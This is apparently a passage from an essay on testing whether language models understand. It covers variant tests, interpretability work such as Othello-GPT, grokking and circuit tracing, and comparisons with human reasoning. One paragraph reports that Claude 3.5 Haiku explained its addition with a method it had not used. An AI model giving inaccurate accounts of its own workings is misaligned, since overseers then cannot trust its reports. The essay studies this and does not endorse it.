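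In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues examined the models' errors and reached a more limited conclusion. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi's team found many errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, for example that the girl can see through the bag. On the team's account, the models could represent what the girl believed but hadn't worked out that a transparent bag lets her see its contents.

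This example shows why a failed variant needs a follow-up. The original failure was compatible with at least two explanations, and adding one sentence to the story helped to separate them. But the extra sentence also supplies part of the inference the model was supposed to make. If it says that she can see the popcorn, the model needs only a short step from "she sees popcorn" to "she believes it is popcorn". And a model that has to be told that people can see through transparent bags has failed to understand something, even if it isn't belief. As with the commuter and the collapsed bridge, one has to specify what the model is supposed to understand.

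GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its mistakes are no guide to current models. A current model's success on Ullman's stories wouldn't prove much either, because they have been online for three years and researchers have discussed them widely. A tester would need new stories that change how the girl learns what is in the bag. She might have packed it herself, for instance, or be unable to read.

### Defining a concept and using it

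Most variant tests change the details of a question. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) changed the task from defining a concept to using it. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly says so.

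The paper's argument concerns why exams work for people. Somebody who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find him out. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if nobody can answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. Let $f^*$ be the correct way of sorting examples and non-examples of a concept, and $F_h$ the set of all the ways in which people sort them, rightly or wrongly. Then a smallest possible set of questions $S$ is a keystone if

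$$f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

The definition covers only people. A model might misunderstand the concept in some way that isn't in $F_h$. It could then answer everything in $S$ correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Prince Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

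To measure it, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, produce their own example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The potemkin rate is the proportion of these tasks a model got wrong for concepts it had defined correctly. It was 0.40 for both producing examples and editing. For judging examples it was 0.55, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that figure so that guessing would score 1, so the models judged about 27 per cent of the examples wrongly.

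They also asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini did so in fewer than 2 per cent. Both figures are half the published scores, which were doubled in the same way.

These results are good evidence that a correct definition is a poor indicator of whether a model can use the concept. Definitions are especially easy to recite because dictionaries and textbooks repeat them in nearly the same words. But for a definition to count as a "keystone", it must be impossible for a person to give it correctly without understanding the concept, and this is doubtful. Plenty of pupils can recite the definition of iambic pentameter and still can't tell whether a line is in it. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give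 their tasks to a comparison group of people.

They anticipated part of this objection and tried adding correct judgements about examples to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they then counted a model as understanding only if it answered ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets all ten right in only 35 per cent of attempts. Their broader conclusion, that high potemkin rates invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding, also seems too strong. It applies more to benchmarks that test definitions than to those that, like many exams, test use of the concept.

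The failures can have different causes. A model that receives words as tokens has no direct access to their sounds, so it may understand what rhyme is and still be bad at finding rhymes. Mistakes about game theory are harder to attribute to missing information, because everything relevant is in the text. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and o3-mini's consistency suggests that at least one of the problems was already shrinking.

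### Harder versions of the same puzzle

Someone who understands how to solve a small puzzle should also be able to solve a larger one of the same kind. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple relied on this idea in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so adding disks quickly makes the solution longer but doesn't change the method.

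Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions of the puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct method in the question didn't help. Shojaee and her colleagues took this as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). His objection to the river-crossing puzzle is decisive, because the versions with a boat for three and six or more pairs of travellers have no solution, and the models had lost marks for failing to solve them. He also pointed out that a full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi is longer than the models could write. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

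The limit on length explains only some of the failures. If each move takes ten tokens to write, fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the models had. But ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and models were already failing at around ten disks. Lawsen's program isn't a clean test of understanding either, because writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and a model could recite the answer.

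Small slips may explain more of the failures than either side's main argument. If a model gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is

$$0.995^{127} \approx 0.53 \text{ for seven disks, and } 0.995^{1023} \approx 0.006 \text{ for ten}$$

The model's score would collapse between seven and ten disks even though its grasp of the method hadn't changed. This would also explain why giving the model the method didn't help. The failure would still count somewhat against the model, because someone who understands the puzzle can look at the pegs, notice a slip and correct it. But a model can score zero on whole puzzles while getting nearly every move right, so the position of the first mistake is more informative than the score.

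*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) has a similar difficulty with length. It asks seven models whether all the logical conditions in a list can be true together. Phi4-reasoning-plus often ran past its output limit, even with lists of moderate length, and the scoring treats these unfinished answers as wrong. The test is better protected against lucky guesses. A model that always said "yes" would be right about every list that has a solution, so a model that says "yes" must also produce a solution, which a program checks against every condition.

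### Tasks that nobody could have memorised

Variants always resemble their originals, so a critic can suspect that a model saw something similar enough in training to help it answer. Some testers therefore try to write tasks that are as unlike the training data as possible. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the moves do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and the foundation keeps the ones it uses for official scores private.

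The best AI system scored about half a per cent when the test came out. In September 2026 the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model has in view during a long game.

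If the games stayed secret, these scores rule out recitation of solutions. They are also strong evidence that Astra can respond sensibly to unfamiliar material, since it had to discover the rules of each game. That is a large part of what the criteria for understanding require, at least for this target. But the two scores come from different systems. Astra fell well short of a perfect score on the standard harness, and the other 37 points came from the same model combined with better software.

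The scores also don't show how far the ability extends. OpenAI could have trained Astra on many other games of the same general type, as a chess player practises on positions that won't come up in the match. This isn't cheating, but the resulting skill at small abstract games may not carry over to footbridges. Scores rose from half a per cent to nearly perfect within six months, which is a reason not to treat a failure on any of these tests as permanent.

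Unsolved mathematical problems also have no answers to memorise. The research organisation Epoch AI has a set of these called FrontierMath Erdős, after the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open questions. As of September 2026, AI had solved 2 of its 68 problems within a fixed budget. The 66 failures aren't evidence of mechanical thinking, because mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.

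The two successes matter more, provided that the problems were really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, explained that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, and that he had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know about those papers. Finding them was useful, but it was closer to looking up an answer than to working one out.

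If a problem really was open and the model's proof is correct, the model can't have recited it. But it may have combined familiar techniques without understanding why they work together, or tried many combinations until one passed a check. A tester could ask the model which step fails without one of the assumptions, then drop that assumption to check the answer. To find out how the model reached the proof, she would have to examine what happened inside the model.

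## Tests that look inside the system

Different processes can produce the same answers. A pupil who has memorised the answers to a hundred sums and a pupil who can add will hand in identical papers if the exam contains only those sums. An examiner can set more sums, but she can't change a number in a pupil's head halfway through one and see what he writes. Researchers can do this with a language model. They can record every number the model calculates on the way to an answer, alter some and let the calculation continue.

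The numbers inside a network have no labels, so researchers first have to work out what they stand for. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to some property of the input, such as its language or a city it mentions.

### From a feature to a causal test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot's verdict on a footbridge depends on the depth of the beams. She could take five steps:

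1. Find a pattern of activity that is stronger for deep beams than for shallow ones.
2. Check that it responds to depth however the question describes it, in inches or centimetres, in English or Finnish.
3. Check that it responds to nothing else, such as the width of the beams or the word "rot".
4. Change the pattern to the one for shallower beams and leave the question as it is.
5. Compare the new answer with a prediction she wrote down beforehand.

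The footbridge could hold ninety people when it was new, and forty after its beams had lost a third of their depth. So if she reduces the beam depth represented inside the chatbot by a third while it assesses the new bridge, it should change its verdict on fifty people from safe to unsafe, but still call thirty safe. If both verdicts change, she may only have made the chatbot more likely to call any bridge unsafe.

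*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge's name in several languages, to descriptions that left out the name, and to pictures. A feature for bridges in general would do that too, so Templeton's team checked that this one reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge. They then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model now said it was the bridge instead of saying it had none.

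This shows that the feature affects what the model says, but it is a cruder test than the footbridge one. The feature would never reach ten times its normal maximum on its own, and constantly talking about a bridge isn't a correct response to any question.

Features are hard to find because a model has more of them than neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers then name each item by looking at the texts that activate it. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a debate about how reliable this is, and cite a paper reporting that sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A name like "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore a hypothesis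 until someone tests it.

A probe is a quicker tool. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activity. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

A positive score means the feature is present. If a probe can distinguish deep beams from shallow ones in questions it wasn't trained on, the system's internal activity must contain information about depth.

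This is only weak evidence that the chatbot uses the information. If a foreigner who doesn't understand Finnish reads a page of it aloud, a Finn who is listening can still learn everything on the page. Similarly, a network's activity contains information about depth as soon as the question mentions it, and a powerful probe may work out things from that activity that the network itself never does. The probe may also have learned to detect something that usually goes with depth, such as the price of the timber. To find out whether the answer depends on the pattern, researchers have to change the network's activity deliberately, which is called an intervention.

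### A board recovered from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if the new disc and another of the player's discs enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so you can't read its current colour directly from a list of moves.

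Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the moves of 20 million random legal Othello games. Each move was a token for one of the 60 squares players can fill. The training data didn't include the rules or which squares were next to each other. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers also tried leaving a quarter of all games out of the training data, by removing those that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network wasn't repeating stored games.

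They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Guessing "empty" for every square would have been wrong 47 per cent of the time. The best of their more powerful probes, which were small networks themselves, were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, while the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network. Training therefore made a large difference, but a probe can extract a good deal of information about the board even from a network that has learned nothing.

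Linear probes did much worse, getting at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. Empty squares are easy to identify, and if the probes got all of them right, they must have got the colour wrong on about 43 per cent of the others, hardly better than guessing. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a single weighted sum cannot compute an either-or of this kind. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were almost always right.

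The intervention is the most important part of the experiment. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board that differed in one square, and let the calculation continue. The network should then have predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board, even though it had received the same list of moves. In 1,000 test positions, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (wrong or missing moves), compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have learned what to do on them from examples. The average there was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

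Li compared the network to a crow that has heard two people call out their Othello moves but has never seen their board. The crow begins to call out legal moves, and the players find seeds on its perch laid out like their game. When they rearrange the seeds, it calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. In the network, when the researchers changed the representation of a disc in one layer, the next layer tended to change it back because it still had access to information from the earlier moves. They therefore had to repeat the change in layer after layer.

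*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study with larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found further support for an internal board. Beckmann and Queloz report that Othello-GPT seems to depend on its internal board less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough when only a few squares are left. Othello-GPT therefore has a suitable inner model of the position, at least for most of the game. But it has no evident grasp of what a game is or why anyone would want to win one, and the researchers hadn't trained this version to win.

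### From memorised sums to a general method

Researchers examined Othello-GPT after its training had finished, but they have also followed a smaller network during training, as it changed from memorising sums to calculating them. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that some networks suddenly learn to solve new problems long after they have got every training example right. They called this grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

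Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from the total if it is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it got nearly all the others right too.

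The method it had learned is easiest to follow on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes an angle of 270° and 5 an angle of 150°. The network doesn't add the angles directly. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines these using two formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\begin{aligned}
\cos(270^\circ + 150^\circ) &= \cos 270^\circ \cos 150^\circ - \sin 270^\circ \sin 150^\circ \\
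&= 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5 \\
\sin(270^\circ + 150^\circ) &= \sin 270^\circ \cos 150^\circ + \cos 270^\circ \sin 150^\circ \\
&= (-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87
\end{aligned}$$

An angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60°, which is two o'clock. Going past the top of the clock subtracts 12 automatically.

The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(60^\circ - 30^\circ c)$, which is highest when the angle for $c$ is also 60°. On the clock, the answer 2 scores 1, but the answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small inaccuracy could give a wrong answer the highest score. The network avoids this by doing the sum on several circles at once and adding the scores. Suppose each hour counts for 150° on a second circle. The answer 2 scores 1 there too, but 1 and 3 score −0.87, which brings the total for 2 to 2 and the totals for 1 and 3 to 0. The next-highest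 totals now belong to the answers 0 and 4, with 1 each, so the right answer's margin has grown from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

They confirmed this by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its already tiny error by 70 per cent.

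They also used the method to trace what happened during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and didn't use the circles. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the circles did more and more damage to its answers to the training sums, so it was coming to depend on the circles. A tester who saw only the answers would have noticed no change, because the network still got the training sums right and did badly on new ones. It got the new sums right only after that, as the memorised answers disappeared. The training penalised large weights, and the trigonometric method needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did.

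At pass 9,000, the network would have failed a variant test with new sums, although it had already built most of a general method. Failing such a test therefore shows that something other than the general method is determining the answers, but not that the method is absent.

Nanda and colleagues point out that analysing even this small network took a lot of manual work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that changing the training settings can produce a quite different mechanism for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometry in a different type of network, one that generates images. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the expectation that a network will skip the memorising phase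 if its design leaves no room for memorising. If so, developers could sometimes rule out recitation in advance instead of testing for it afterwards.

### The route to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than these networks, and people use it for ordinary questions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built a replacement model, a copy in which 30 million features replace parts of the original that are hard to interpret. In this copy, they could see which features strengthened which others. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the word "Austin".

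The copy is imperfect, so the researchers tested this route on the original model. They had fixed the feature labels before measuring any effects. Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features that prompt the model to name a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

Then they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, which they had taken from a question about Oakland. The question still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing a feature can make a model fail for many reasons, but a model is much less likely to give the right capital of a different state by accident. If the model had only stored a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", there would have been no Texas step to replace.

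Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model had stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which bypassed Texas and contributed to the same answer. So the model both worked the answer out and, to some extent, recited it.

The same paper contains evidence about whether models plan. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a rhyming second line that ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", a different last word became more likely. Making the same change at any other point in the line had no effect. So the model had at least selected a rhyme in advance. This counts somewhat against the comparison with stochastic parrots, although planning a rhyme is very different from intending to tell somebody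 something.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. The experiments show that a language model can take an intermediate step or plan a rhyme, but they don't show how often it does.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary of findings by Anthropic's researchers, one part of the model estimated that the sum was about 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and a third computed that it ended in 95. The first two results are enough to choose 95 over 85 and 105.

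When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the 6 and the 9 and carry the 1. That method works, but the model hadn't used it. People also give mistaken accounts of their own reasons, so this doesn't by itself set the model apart. It does show that an explanation can be correct, relevant and well put without describing the process that produced the answer.

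Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues interpreted similar findings more sceptically in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by a general method or from memory. A small share of the neurons accounted for most of the models' arithmetic ability, and each followed a narrow rule, such as favouring certain answers when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. No single rule was enough to add two numbers, but together the rules usually gave the right answer the highest score.

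A model that relies on a collection of narrow rules, each covering a limited range, might well go wrong on numbers that few of its rules cover. This is a good reason to expect sudden failures like the one Kripke's sceptic imagined.

However, using several partial methods isn't a fault in itself. "Ends in 5" is a result modulo 10, which one can also get by moving around a circle with ten positions. Beckmann and Queloz cite research that describes ordinary addition in language models using such circles. Even the network that learned to add modulo 113 combines five partial results, each of which is too imprecise to clearly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. Nobody calls this network a bag of heuristics, because the five results together give the right answer for practically every pair of numbers, and for the same reason each time. So the number of partial methods matters less than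 whether one explanation covers all the cases the model gets right.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict something very accurately without having found the law behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict how the planets would move. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

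$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers then gave the network some extra training to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if it had been using something like Newton's law to predict the orbits. But its predictions of the force were poor, and the formula that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's. The formula even changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

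This was an indirect test of what the network contained. The researchers tested what it could easily learn from a few examples, assuming that a network that already contains the law will quickly learn to use it. The network might have contained the law in a form that the extra training couldn't use, although the law would then be of little use for anything except orbits.

The network may still have understood something. Johannes Kepler accurately described the orbits of the planets decades before Newton explained them. It would be strange to deny that Kepler understood how planets move, though he didn't understand why they move as they do. Predicting orbits well is therefore poor evidence of being able to explain them. The same caution applies to the footbridge, because a chatbot could learn from thousands of accident reports how many people each type of bridge can hold and have nothing inside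 it that corresponds to the way beams carry loads.

### Three tiers, and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz use evidence of this kind to distinguish three tiers of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and they sort the tiers by what the system connects.

| Tier | What the system connects | Main example | Effect of intervening |
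|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions and images of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature | With the feature at ten times its maximum, the model said it was the bridge |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's board | With one square altered, the network predicted the moves that were legal on the new board |
| Principled | Many facts under one rule | Addition modulo 113 | Without one of the five circles, the predictions became much worse |

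Each tier corresponds to something a person might lack. The commuter who got his sentence from the newspaper has the concepts of rot and a bridge and knows a fact connecting them, but he doesn't know the principle that a beam's strength depends on the square of its depth.

The tiers let us say which kind of understanding somebody is claiming for a model, but I don't think reaching one of them is enough for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the objection that a climate simulation can contain jet streams that nobody programmed into it, and a clever classifier could find them, but nobody would say the simulation understands jet streams. They answer that Othello-GPT's board has a simple form, that its layout resembles a real board, and that changing it changes the network's predictions. The last point doesn't separate the two cases, because changing a simulated jet stream would also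 change the simulated weather. A pocket calculator raises the same problem for the third tier, because it understands nothing but adds by a compact, general method that works for every sum that fits on its display.

The calculator can't connect adding to the other things one would need to understand. It can't use a sum to work out whether fifty people are too many for a bridge, or notice that "minus three eggs" is an absurd answer. Neither can the network that adds modulo 113. A third-tier mechanism is better evidence of understanding when found in a large language model, if the model also uses the mechanism's results to answer questions about people and eggs. Researchers would have to show this separately, because finding the mechanism doesn't prove it.

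Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles a model learned in training from the ability to discover a new one while answering a question. They say language models usually find the second difficult. That was a fair summary of older results, but it is out of date given GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player has to discover the rules.

Their more lasting point may be that sophisticated and shallow mechanisms exist side by side in the same model, and often work on the same question. They call this a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the score of every sport, including football. Another starts from the name and raises the score of basketball. The first pathway uses no information about Jordan, but it still contributes to the right answer.

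Sometimes a shallow mechanism overrides a sounder one. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies in which researchers found a circuit (a group of parts that together carry out one calculation) that correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid. Other circuits responded to whether the statements were plausible and could outweigh it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

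Researchers can also weaken one of the two kinds of mechanism while leaving the other mostly intact. Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the weights in a model that each seemed to matter for only a few inputs. The model got worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

If Beckmann and Queloz are right, "Does this model understand addition?" may have no single answer, because the model contains some mechanisms that amount to a grasp of addition and others that don't. Researchers can more easily investigate which mechanisms produced a particular answer. The mixture also makes a good record less reassuring. An engineer who has judged a hundred bridges correctly probably used the same understanding each time, but a model might have used the formula for ninety and a superficial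 clue for the other ten, and nobody could tell from its verdicts which ten.

### Concepts available for many questions

Most of these studies trace one answer at a time. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for concepts that a model can use for many different purposes, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool is the Jacobian lens, named after a mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how strongly a piece of internal activity affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. The lens picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", which the researchers call the J-space.

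Anthropic's researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace. In global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the work with one of the researchers before it came out, and Anthropic developed its report partly in response to their questions.

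*A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary of the findings, gives the example of France. Once the concept of France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers kept the model from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but could no longer do more demanding tasks.

Both findings bear on understanding, if they hold up. A concept that supplies the answers to several questions is closer to what Brandom and Hills require than a stored link between "France" and "Paris", which can answer only one. And if a model can chat fluently with the J-space switched off, fluent chat is even weaker evidence of understanding than the imitation game suggested. However, Anthropic was studying its own model, and the summary doesn't make clear exactly which abilities disappeared. Hugging Face's *J-Space*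 reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download, which is a start towards independent confirmation.

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by describing brain activity that is "consciously accessible". Hugging Face concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has experiences. Understanding depends on whether the model can use the concept of France to answer different questions.

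### "It is still a mechanism"

A critic may accept all these findings and reply that the model is still mechanical. That is true if "mechanical" means physically caused or carried out by a computable procedure, but it was already true before anyone looked inside. If researchers had looked for a mechanism and found none, the critic would hardly have concluded that the model understood.

The network that learned to add modulo 113 shows why this reply misses the point. It was a mechanism both after 1,400 passes, when it had memorised its sums, and after 14,000, when it could calculate new ones. It had become less mechanical only in the sense that it relied less on rote. Keller and Eisenmann use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between describing an information-processing system by the problem it solves, by the procedure it follows, and by the physical parts that carry the procedure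 out. Both sides agree that the system has physical parts and follows a procedure. They disagree about which procedure it follows, and reciting is a different procedure from calculating.

The critic has a better reply, based on the formal sense, that the researchers supplied the label "Texas" and the model contains only a pattern of numbers that raises some scores and lowers others. On this view, swapping that pattern for another is just more symbol manipulation. No intervention can refute this, because every intervention changes numbers.

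But the experiments do show how well the manipulation of symbols fits what they mean to us. When researchers replace the Texas pattern with the California pattern, the model gives the capital of California. Researchers have now found rules of the kind Haugeland described, which work on form but fit meaning, for some state capitals, the squares of an Othello board and sums on a circle. Whether the Texas pattern is really about Texas is a further question. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, the answer depends partly on a chain of causes leading back to the state itself, and probes and interventions can't reach most of that chain because it lies outside the model.

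## Giving people the same tests and weighing mixed results

If people would fail a test too, the test can't show that a chatbot lacks something they have. Critics often don't check how people would do, because they assume that someone who understands a problem can solve every version of it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 language models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, and the models often repeated the stock solution to the original. The paper says a human can solve one of the variants "instantly", which is probably true of that variant. But psychologists have known for decades that people solve some versions of a problem and fail others with the same structure. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the critics' bias, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated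 idea of human competence.

### Logic and believable conclusions

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. Many people agree that if all students read, and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be people who aren't students. People spot the mistake more easily when an argument of the same form concludes that some students are professors. In one classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90 per cent of the time.

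For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave newly written reasoning problems to people and to models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable.

They also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule you have to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D and 3. They do better if the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. In an earlier study, even mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time. Participants in the new study did no better overall than if they had picked two cards at random, which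 gives the right answer one time in six. The models generally did better than the participants.

Nobody concludes from this that mathematicians don't understand the word "if". People who understand still do better on problems about some subjects than others, so understanding can't require answering equally well on every subject. But someone who turns over the 3 just because the rule mentions a 3 may well have answered by rote on that occasion. The human results make it easier to credit a model with an ability despite its mistakes, but they don't make a rote answer count as understanding.

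The similar mistakes may also have different origins. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied them from human-written text. Alternatively, expecting believable statements may help a model predict text, much as it helps people in everyday situations, where their beliefs are mostly true.

### Small changes and irrelevant details

The most thorough recent comparison on small changes is *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), in which 142 people and 46 models read short everyday stories and chose between two endings. People chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 90.

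Changing one word often caused errors. When the soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove, nearly everybody said that the soup got warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, it should have gotten colder, but people and models often still chose "warmer". Yet when people were told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, and asked where it had been, they reliably chose the table. They evidently knew that a stove heats only what is on it, but often failed to use this when predicting whether the soup would get warmer or colder.

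Some of these mistakes may be sensible guesses about the writer's intentions, since a stove mentioned in a story usually matters. But such guesses don't explain why people consistently said that a wagon would move if Ali sat in it and pushed on it. Inattention alone doesn't explain the mistakes either, because when a second group of 70 people were shown the questions they had got wrong a second time, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them.

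Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models and found some neurons that responded to a story's particular content and others that responded to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons reduced the resemblance between the models' answers and people's more than disturbing the structure-sensitive ones did. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday reasoning. The evidence about people is indirect, because the researchers could alter only the models, and different processes can produce the same mistakes. The model that best matched people's answers got only 61 per cent right, and the most accurate models resembled people less.

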